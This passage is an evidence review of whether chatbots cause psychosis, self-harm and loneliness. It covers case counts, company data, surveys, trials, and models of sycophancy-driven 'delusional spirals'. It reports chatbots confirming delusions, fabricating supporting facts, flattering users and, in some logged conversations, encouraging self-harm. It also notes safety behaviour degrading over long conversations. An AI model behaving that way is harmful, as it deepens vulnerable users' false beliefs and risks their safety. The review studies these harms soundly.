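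He counted only the cases in the last row as AI psychosis in the strict sense. They make up a tenth of the total, which gave him an estimate of one per 100,000 people a year. Because there are only six of them, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 4% to 20% through chance alone.

The strict estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, but it doesn't measure excess cases. It leaves out people with a risk factor who would have stayed well without the chatbot, and it includes people with no known risk factor who would have become ill anyway. There could easily be six people in the second group. Before ChatGPT existed, Jongsma and colleagues found a rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 166 of 623,400 people would develop one each year. Many of the 166 would have no risk factor that a friend knew about, and by 2025 plenty of them would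 have been talking to a chatbot.

Surveying clinicians has not produced a better estimate. *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, from JMIR Publications, collected 97 submissions in early 2026. Of those who answered a question about cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, a third said yes. The published summary describes the same answers as encounters with people who used AI for mental health, which is a much broader group. Nobody asked the clinicians how many patients they had seen in total, so neither version gives a rate among patients.

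### What the companies can see

Chatbot companies have the conversations themselves, which hospitals do not. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, with some overlap between the two groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

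Those numbers are no higher than we would expect from base rates. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, 6.4 million of them would have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, more than 11 times the number who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week. In American national surveys, around 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, and that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases also flags people who are well. Suppose, for example, that 100 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic emergency and the system finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.061% of the other users, that adds 610 people. The system then flags 700 people, or 0.07% of users, and nearly nine in ten of them are not in an emergency. The system will also miss people who are deluded but sound sensible in writing.

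A weekly figure can't be turned into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published research that looks more directly at the chatbot's part in the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of the conversations, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. They found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or confronting a supposed conspirator.

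These percentages correspond to about 1,140 and 720 conversations, which are not counts of psychotic people. Some users had come to believe that the police were watching them, and others had been misled about whether somebody was in love with them. Most commonly, a user sought confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user built further on the answer. This pattern fits well with the idea that chatbots strengthen beliefs people already have. Many users had brought the belief with them, and a single conversation can't show how strongly they held it the day before or what became of it a month later.

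Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase continued gradually over several months, and a new model should produce a sudden step. Personal topics became more common, which explains only part of the rise, because the rate also went up within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of those they rated.

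It is tempting to line all these percentages up, because they look so similar.

| Source | Cases | As a share of | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose chatbot use apparently worsened psychosis | Mental health patients at one centre | 40 months | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Patients with any possible psychiatric harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients in one region | 33 months | 0.070% |
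| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which a user seemed to adopt a distorted belief | Claude conversations | About 1 week | 0.048% |

Bergson and colleagues are wrong to write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's share of users is five times larger, covers one week instead of more than three years, and includes people whose symptoms had nothing to do with the chatbot. The Danish share almost exactly matches OpenAI's, but this is clearly a coincidence, since the Danish cases include eating disorders and obsessions. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that published estimates may differ so sharply because their definitions differ.

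### What teenagers report

The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about chatbots, and the rates they found are far higher than any in the hospital or company data. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. At least one of 13 kinds of harm was reported by 47.1%, but these also included requests for personal information that made them uncomfortable.

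It is not clear whether the 47.1% and 14.7% are shares of all the teenagers surveyed or only of the roughly 60% who had used a chatbot. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* applies the 47.1% to all the teenagers in one passage and to chatbot users in another, while Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, applies it only to users. If the 14.7% is a share of users, about 307 teenagers reported being encouraged to self-harm. If it is a share of all the teenagers, about 510 did, which is about a quarter of users.

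The survey answers may be unreliable. Boys and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that LGBTQ+ teenagers faced more risk online. Some teenagers give extreme answers to surveys for fun, which might explain part of the pattern. A teenager might also describe a dark role-play or a clumsy reply about self-harm as encouragement.

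Even if half of the reports were jokes or misunderstandings, at least 7% of users would still have received such replies, too many to dismiss as isolated failures. But the questions were about what chatbots had written, so the results do not show how many teenagers then harmed themselves, or how many were already thinking about it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high-school students said they had considered attempting suicide. With so many already at risk, harmful replies could add to self-harm even if most teenagers ignored them.

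### Why national figures may show nothing

If chatbots cause many additional episodes, national statistics should eventually rise. American suicide figures have not risen so far. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 49,476 suicides in the United States in 2022 and 49,316 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The provisional count for 2024 was slightly lower again. The share of high-school students who had considered suicide was also a little lower in 2023 (20.4%) than in 2021 (about 22%).

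The flat national suicide total is some evidence against a very large effect. If chatbots had raised the total by 10%, almost 5,000 more people would have died each year, and something else would have had to prevent about as many deaths to keep the total flat. A smaller effect could easily be hidden. If a third of Americans used chatbots and this raised their suicide rate by 5%, the national total would rise by about 1.7%, or 820 deaths. The total rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatbot use was also much lower in 2023 than in 2025, so the early figures are a weak test.

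Even less data is available for psychosis. The United States has no national register of new psychotic disorders, and the earlier rate of 26.6 per 100,000 provides a baseline but no trend. The baseline is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7 and wide variation between places.

If Alexander's strict estimate of one case per 100,000 people a year were right, and none of those cases would have occurred without chatbots, the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders would rise from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, or 3.8%. A single clinic would not notice so small a rise, and even a region with perfect records would struggle to detect it. The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so one would expect about 372 new psychotic disorders there each year. Chatbots would add 14, but chance alone can move a yearly count of that size up or down by about 38.

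In a country as large as the United States, chance would matter much less, because the rise would be about 3,400 cases on a base of 90,000, while random variation would be roughly 600. But cannabis use, migration and doctors' diagnostic habits also affect how many people receive a diagnosis, and a modest change in any of them could hide a rise of 3.8% or create a false one. The figures would also show any rise late, because people are often psychotic for months before they get treatment.

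An effect too small to notice in a whole population could still seriously endanger some of its members. Suppose that in a population of 100,000, 1,000 people talk to a chatbot for hours every day. If the one additional case always came from that group, and the group's risk was otherwise average, its yearly rate would rise from 26.6 to 126.6 per 100,000, almost five times as high. The rate in the whole population would rise by less than 4%.

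## Whether more use and constant availability bring more harm

If chatbots do most of their damage to a small group who talk to them for hours every day, illness should become more common as use increases. Austin Bradford Hill, a British epidemiologist, included this dose-response pattern in his 1965 list of features that help to distinguish a cause from an association. His example was lung cancer, which kills more people the more cigarettes they smoke a day. Epidemiologists value the pattern because anyone who blames something other than smoking has to find another factor that rises with the number of cigarettes.

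This reasoning works best when the people at risk do not choose their own dose. For example, being suicidal had not led Austrians to move to regions where a newspaper sold well. Chatbot users decide how long they talk, and if illness makes people talk for longer, the substitution view also predicts a dose-response pattern.

The pattern could be steep even if chatbots harmed nobody. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users are becoming ill for unrelated reasons, and that 40% of them use a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of the users who are well:

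| | Well | Becoming ill | Share becoming ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 9,900 | 400 | 3.9% |
| Less often | 89,100 | 600 | 0.7% |

The heavy users are almost six times as likely to be ill, purely because illness leads people to use chatbots more. Finding no link between amount of use and illness would not rule out harm from chatbots either, since harm might begin only above a certain amount of use, or chatbots might stabilize some heavy users while making others worse.

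### What heavy users report

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, of 20,847 Americans in spring 2025. About one in ten used AI at least daily, and 32% of these had at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of the others. The odds were about 30% higher for daily users (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

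However, scores did not keep rising with use. On a 27-point scale, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, but those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. The link also held only for personal use, not for work or school. That could mean personal conversations cause the harm, or that unhappy people have more of them. Adjusting for social media use made no difference, so a general habit of being online probably doesn't explain the result. Perlis and colleagues say their data fit reverse causation just as well as harm from AI.

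In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a questionnaire about early psychotic symptoms and the distress these caused. A score of 20 or more suggests that a clinician should assess the person further, but it is not a diagnosis. People who had used generative AI averaged 13.90 and people who never had averaged 13.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who used it several times a day averaged 21.75, compared with 12.71 for less frequent users.

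The two comparisons do not establish that ordinary use is safe or that heavy use is dangerous. The heaviest group made up 13% of users, so even if AI had caused that group's entire nine-point gap, the average for all users would have risen by only about 1.2 points. The survey included just 106 people who had never used AI, too few to detect so small a rise.

Buck and Maheux also found that people with high scores had more separate conversations a day but did not clearly have longer ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that very long sessions are the problem, although only 95 people said their sessions typically lasted more than half an hour. Buck and Maheux also cite earlier research in which people at risk of psychosis overused other digital media, as the substitution view would predict.

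The pattern for suicidal thoughts is similar. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, of whom 18% had suicidal thoughts at least sometimes in the past year. Those people were no more likely than others to use AI for their mental health in a typical week (adjusted odds ratio 1.03), but they were more likely to be heavy users, for instance using it every day or for an hour on three or four days a week (adjusted odds ratio 2.42, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95).

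The survey had only 99 heavy users, so the size of the link is uncertain. The direction of causation is even less clear, because the survey measured time spent discussing mental health problems, and people with suicidal thoughts have more to discuss. The question about suicidal thoughts also covered the previous year, so some people may have had them before they started using AI.

### Which comes first

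Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or follows it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later tended to feel lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

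The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn thinks that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. That is plausible, but the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness rests on the weaker of the two measures, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes an earlier longitudinal study in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse.

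Even if heavier chatbot use clearly came before symptoms, that would not prove it caused them. A person in the first weeks of a psychotic illness may start talking to a chatbot more before any questionnaire picks up the symptoms, so the use would seem to come first. Surveys taken months apart can also miss an entire episode. The San Francisco woman who looked for her dead brother went from a few sleepless nights to a hospital ward and home again within weeks.

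### Experiments that assign the dose

A randomized trial can separate the effect of chatbot use from people's reasons for using it only if the researchers assign how much each person uses it. The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a project by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. But they mostly did not assign the amount of use, because participants decided whether to continue after the five minutes.

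Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and socializing less. The analysis adjusted for their initial loneliness and sociability, which removes some reverse causation. It could not adjust for events during the month, such as a break-up that made someone both lonelier and more talkative. Although the paper's title includes the word "randomized", this part of the trial is therefore observational.

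People randomly assigned to the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. But the two versions also differed in tone and content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. Usage was also low. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas the patients in the case reports often talked for hours.

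*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of dose, which was how strongly a chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute varied this by adjusting a language model's internal workings. At the lowest setting the model was cold and formal, and at the highest it joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

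Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest, which people found off-putting. On average, participants with the warmer models felt six points sadder on a 100-point scale when the conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. But their emotional health was no different from that of participants with the colder models, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

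That is good evidence against a broad effect of warmth on emotional health over a month, but it tells us almost nothing about psychosis. At the usual rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, the expected number in this trial was:

2,028 × (26.6 ÷ 100,000) × (28 ÷ 365) = about 0.04

Researchers would have to run about 24 such trials to expect one case. Even if warm chatbots doubled the risk, any one trial would most likely have no cases.

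Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth, not the amount of use. To study repeated use, they compared participants who had talked to the AI for a month with another 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. People's emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after a single one, while a month of political conversations seemed to improve it. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the rest of the trial.

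In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the assistants' websites. The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

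This trial is the best evidence so far that ordinary use can add to loneliness, but it does not show that harm simply rises with use. People who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, although people with older accounts did. The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group failed to finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

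### Awake, alone and still talking

A chatbot that is always available could harm someone by keeping them awake, taking the place of other people and offering no obvious point to stop. Its replies may also change as the conversation gets longer. Researchers have studied some of these possible routes to harm much better than others.

Sleep is the biggest gap in the evidence. Many of the case reports mention lost sleep, but none of the surveys and trials described here reported sleep as a separate outcome, and Fang and colleagues did not record what time of day people used the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes that researchers measure how people sleep on the night after a conversation. Chatbot companies could presumably start studying this, because they can see when each message arrives.

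Message times alone would not show whether a chatbot disturbs sleep, though. Insomnia is often an early symptom of mania, so a message at three in the morning could come from someone the chatbot has kept awake or from someone who already couldn't sleep. How the chatbot replies also matters. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might treat this as play and "subtly reinforce it".

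There is better evidence that chatbots displace human contact. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Small exchanges like these may explain part of the fall in loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less human interaction and lower well-being. It followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year, but only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. Those who did not answer may include people who had become seriously ill.

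Contact with therapists may matter more for people at risk. Ueda and colleagues surveyed 511 people who used AI for their mental health and had ever seen a professional, asking whether their visits had changed since they started using AI. About 28% said they went less often and 14% more often. Among heavy users, 51% said they went less often. Some of these people may have finished treatment or run out of money, and the survey relied on their memories. If the chatbot did replace a therapist, the person lost someone who might have noticed a delusion or a suicidal crisis. No study has yet followed people from a loss of contact to an episode.

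A chatbot conversation also has no natural end. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. OpenAI instead prompts people to take a break during very long sessions, but its statement includes no figures on how many then stop.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. But a user who is already absorbed may be more likely to invite such replies and less likely to leave, so these findings do not show that the romance or the claims kept people talking.

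### How long conversations change the chatbot

The last step is the easiest to test, because researchers can assign a history to a chatbot but not to a patient. A language model bases each reply on its context window, the text it can take in at once. The first version of ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the start of a conversation. Some later models can handle more than a million tokens (words or parts of words), and many chatbots also store memories between conversations. A delusion a user has developed over weeks can therefore shape the next answer.

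*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 116-turn conversation between ChatGPT and a researcher playing an invented user called Lee. Lee gradually came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and ChatGPT increasingly went along with him. The researchers then gave five models the same 12 worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Each message came with no history, with the first 50 turns or with all 116, and the models treated the history as their own. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

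| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Slightly less risky and safer |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with the full history. This is a dose-response pattern, and reverse causation cannot explain it because the researchers chose how much history to include. But the score measures the chatbot's behaviour, not anyone's health. Claude and GPT-5.2 moved in the opposite direction. They seemed to treat the long history as a sign that Lee was unwell, and often used their relationship with him to encourage him to get help.

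The experiment was limited because Nicholls and colleagues mostly collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and history, and used a developers' interface instead of the ordinary apps. Their longer history was also more delusional than the shorter one, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate. *DelusionEval* (2026), a Stanford test that replays real conversations to newer models, partly separates them. When given more of the conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 behaved in delusional ways more often and discouraged violence less often, and the build-up of such material in earlier messages did not fully explain the change.

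OpenAI had acknowledged the general problem in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer after many messages, because parts of its safety training "may degrade". By October the company reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The Stanford results suggest that the problem persisted in later models, although the two tests measured different things.

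These differences between models also make the surveys harder to interpret. An hour a day with GPT-4o in 2025 may have been a very different exposure from an hour a day with a model that becomes more careful as a conversation goes on, but a survey that counts only hours treats them as the same. It also combines time spent on recipes and homework with time spent on conversations about secret messages.

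### Forums are open all night too

Search engines and large forums are also available at all hours, so availability alone does not set chatbots apart. When Ueda and colleagues asked where people usually turn with mental health concerns, AI ranked below search engines and social media. If a sleepless person would otherwise have spent the same hours reading a forum, the chatbot may not have reduced their sleep.

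A chatbot answers every message within seconds, whereas a forum user has to wait for someone who is awake and interested. A search engine returns pages that somebody else wrote for a general reader. Forums can also drift if doubters leave and believers stay, but this takes many people, while the drift in GPT-4o's replies required only one user.

Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to spend the same late hours with a chatbot or on a forum. The closest study is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, whose software blocked AI assistants but left forums, search engines and social media open. Participants' loneliness fell slightly relative to the other group, which suggests that they did not simply move to something equally isolating. But most of them used AI for practical tasks, so many could turn to a colleague or relative instead, whereas someone absorbed in a delusion might go straight to a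 forum where other people share it.

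## Whether a chatbot's agreement drives false beliefs

A chatbot and a forum full of believers can both tell someone that a delusion is true. The substitution view therefore depends partly on how often each agrees and how much agreement changes what people believe.

Much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from how developers train them. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people rate or compare replies, then train the model to produce more of the kinds people prefer. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest that a model may also agree because it treats a request for help with an idea as a request for examples that support it, or because it continues in line with what the user has already written.

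OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 showed how easily training on user approval can go wrong. Users soon posted replies in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans and applauded people for stopping their medication, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said that the new training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its routine tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The episode may also serve as a natural experiment on the effects of sycophancy, but the withdrawal only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which was still fairly sycophantic.

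### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

It is tempting to think that flattery could mislead only a gullible or unwell person. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what she believes to be evidence. In their example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out giving each possibility a 50% chance. Each round of the conversation then has four steps:

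1. She voices an opinion. The more strongly she suspects that vaccines are dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The chatbot draws two facts about vaccines. Each has a 40% chance of being alarming, such as a report of a severe reaction, and a 60% chance of being reassuring. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot gives her one piece of information. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply offers whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
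4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She assumes that the reply was impartial.

Suppose she voices a suspicion and the chatbot tells her about a severe reaction. Such a report is more likely if vaccines are dangerous (60%) than if they are safe (40%), so her new belief is:

chance that vaccines are dangerous = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

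She would be right to make this change if the chatbot had picked the fact at random. But a sycophantic reply would have been alarming whatever the truth was, so it gave her no evidence about vaccines. She is now more likely to voice a suspicion in the next round, which makes another alarming reply more likely. A second alarming reply raises her confidence to 69%, and it passes 99% once she has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

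Chandra and colleagues call a user's growing belief in the falsehood a delusional spiral, and call the spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% certain of it within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each share of sycophantic replies, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

With an impartial chatbot, an unlucky run of facts occasionally misled the user, but under the model's probabilities this happens in at most 0.8% of conversations. The rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral. Those replies had no connection with the truth, so the direction of the user's beliefs depended on the opinions she happened to voice early on.

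Some of this harm comes from false information rather than from agreement. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level, because its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

They roughly estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, based on a study of medical and mathematical questions. That is probably too high for this purpose, because the study counted every change of answer after a user objected, including changes from wrong to right. According to Batista and Griffiths, the models in the study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

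### True facts and fair warnings

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would prevent spirals. Their chatbot reported only true facts but, when it was being sycophantic, chose whichever of its two facts suited the user better. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with sycophancy.

Suppose the chatbot in the model always selects facts in this way. When the user voices a suspicion, she hears an alarming fact unless both of the chatbot's facts are reassuring, so she hears one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears an alarming fact only if both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. At first she voices each opinion equally often, so she hears alarming facts 40% of the time, as she would from an impartial chatbot. But once her suspicion passes about 71%, she hears more alarming facts than reassuring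 ones, and from then on she tends to drift further from the truth, although every reply is accurate. Hearing three more alarming facts than reassuring ones is enough to take her past that point.

Another remedy is to warn people that chatbots can be sycophantic. In the model, a warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how often this one is sycophantic, so she uses each reply to revise her opinion of both the chatbot and vaccines. If she starts by assuming that about half of the replies are sycophantic, an alarming report after she voices a suspicion raises her belief in it from 50% to only 53%, instead of 60%.

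The warning made catastrophic spirals much rarer. The rate fell once at least 60% of the replies were sycophantic, because a warned user can tell that a chatbot is flattering her if it nearly always agrees. Spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, because she can't easily tell occasional flattery from an honest reply that happens to agree with her. The chatbot that selected true facts did more damage to a warned user than the one that invented facts, probably because she found the selection harder to detect.

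The remaining danger is statistically significant but small. Probability theory implies that a user who understands the chatbot this well will become 99% certain of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Real people may do worse. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling.

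In the model, a friend, a guru or a forum that agreed as often as a chatbot would have the same effect. Chandra and colleagues mention flattered rulers and teenagers who feed each other's worries. The same user would almost always have stayed out of a spiral with an impartial partner, which supports a causal role for agreement. But the model can't show whether she would have found another agreeable partner. To treat the chatbot as substitutable, one would have to argue that the other partner would have agreed as readily and for as many rounds.

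The user in the model also hears from nobody else. If the chatbot selects true facts, two independent facts for each reply would be enough, on average, to correct even a convinced user's false belief. If the chatbot makes things up, she would need more than five. This suggests that sycophancy is much more dangerous to someone who has stopped talking to other people.

The model is less convincing as an account of illness. Unlike someone with a clinical delusion, this user would give up her belief after enough reassuring facts. The model still allows for vulnerability. People with delusions tend to reach firm conclusions on less evidence than others, and a user who acted on her suspicion at 90% certainty would need a surplus of only six alarming reports instead of 12.

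### What 19 people's conversations show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the study that linked romantic messages with longer conversations, contains much more about sycophancy. Its 19 participants contributed 391,562 messages. Many of the participants came from a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred some of the others. The researchers used a language model to sort the messages into 28 categories, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human raters.

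More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot ascribed great significance to the user or their ideas. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". However, the researchers also counted summaries of what the user had just written as sycophancy, and these appear in plenty of ordinary, helpful conversations. The researchers had no such conversations for comparison, so it is hard to say how unusual these chatbots were.

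The users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The Bayesian model describes such cases poorly, because a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal person may confirm their hopelessness, which is not a factual belief that further evidence could correct.

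Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same messages to study who influenced whom. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades as the conversation goes on. The user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages and their own, so the model has four routes of influence.

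| Route | Turns until half the effect has gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User to the same user's later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longer and built up. For about a quarter of its messages, this effect multiplied the odds of another delusional message by more than seven. This makes sense because a chatbot's context window includes its own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can keep a delusion going after the user starts it. If they are right, a chatbot that flatters less could still do harm by staying consistent with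 what it wrote earlier.

The chatbot's influence on the user matters most for the substitution view. Mehta and colleagues found that the chatbots' messages helped to predict the users' next messages, even after accounting for what the users had already written. Their statistical model fitted much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. If the chatbots had merely echoed the users, their messages would not have improved the predictions.

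Statisticians call this Granger causality, but despite the name it does not prove that one thing caused the other. Suppose a user becomes increasingly excited during a sleepless night, and the chatbot spells out a grand theory that the user has only hinted at. The chatbot's delusional message would come first even if the user was about to write the same thing. The labels could also exaggerate the effect, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. It might have labelled a user's "yes, exactly" as delusional only because of what the chatbot had just written.

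A bigger limitation is that all 19 people in the study had experienced delusions and had given their conversations to researchers studying harm from chatbots. The data leave out people who had similar conversations without becoming deluded, people whose chatbots talked them out of a strange idea, and people who became deluded without any chatbot. The logs can therefore show how a spiral unfolds, but not how often such conversations lead to one or whether these 19 people would have stayed well without the chatbot.

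### Experiments on agreement

Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to give people delusions to see what a chatbot does to them, but researchers can test the effect of agreement on less important beliefs. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their best guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence. The researchers randomly assigned how the chatbot chose its sequences.

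| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

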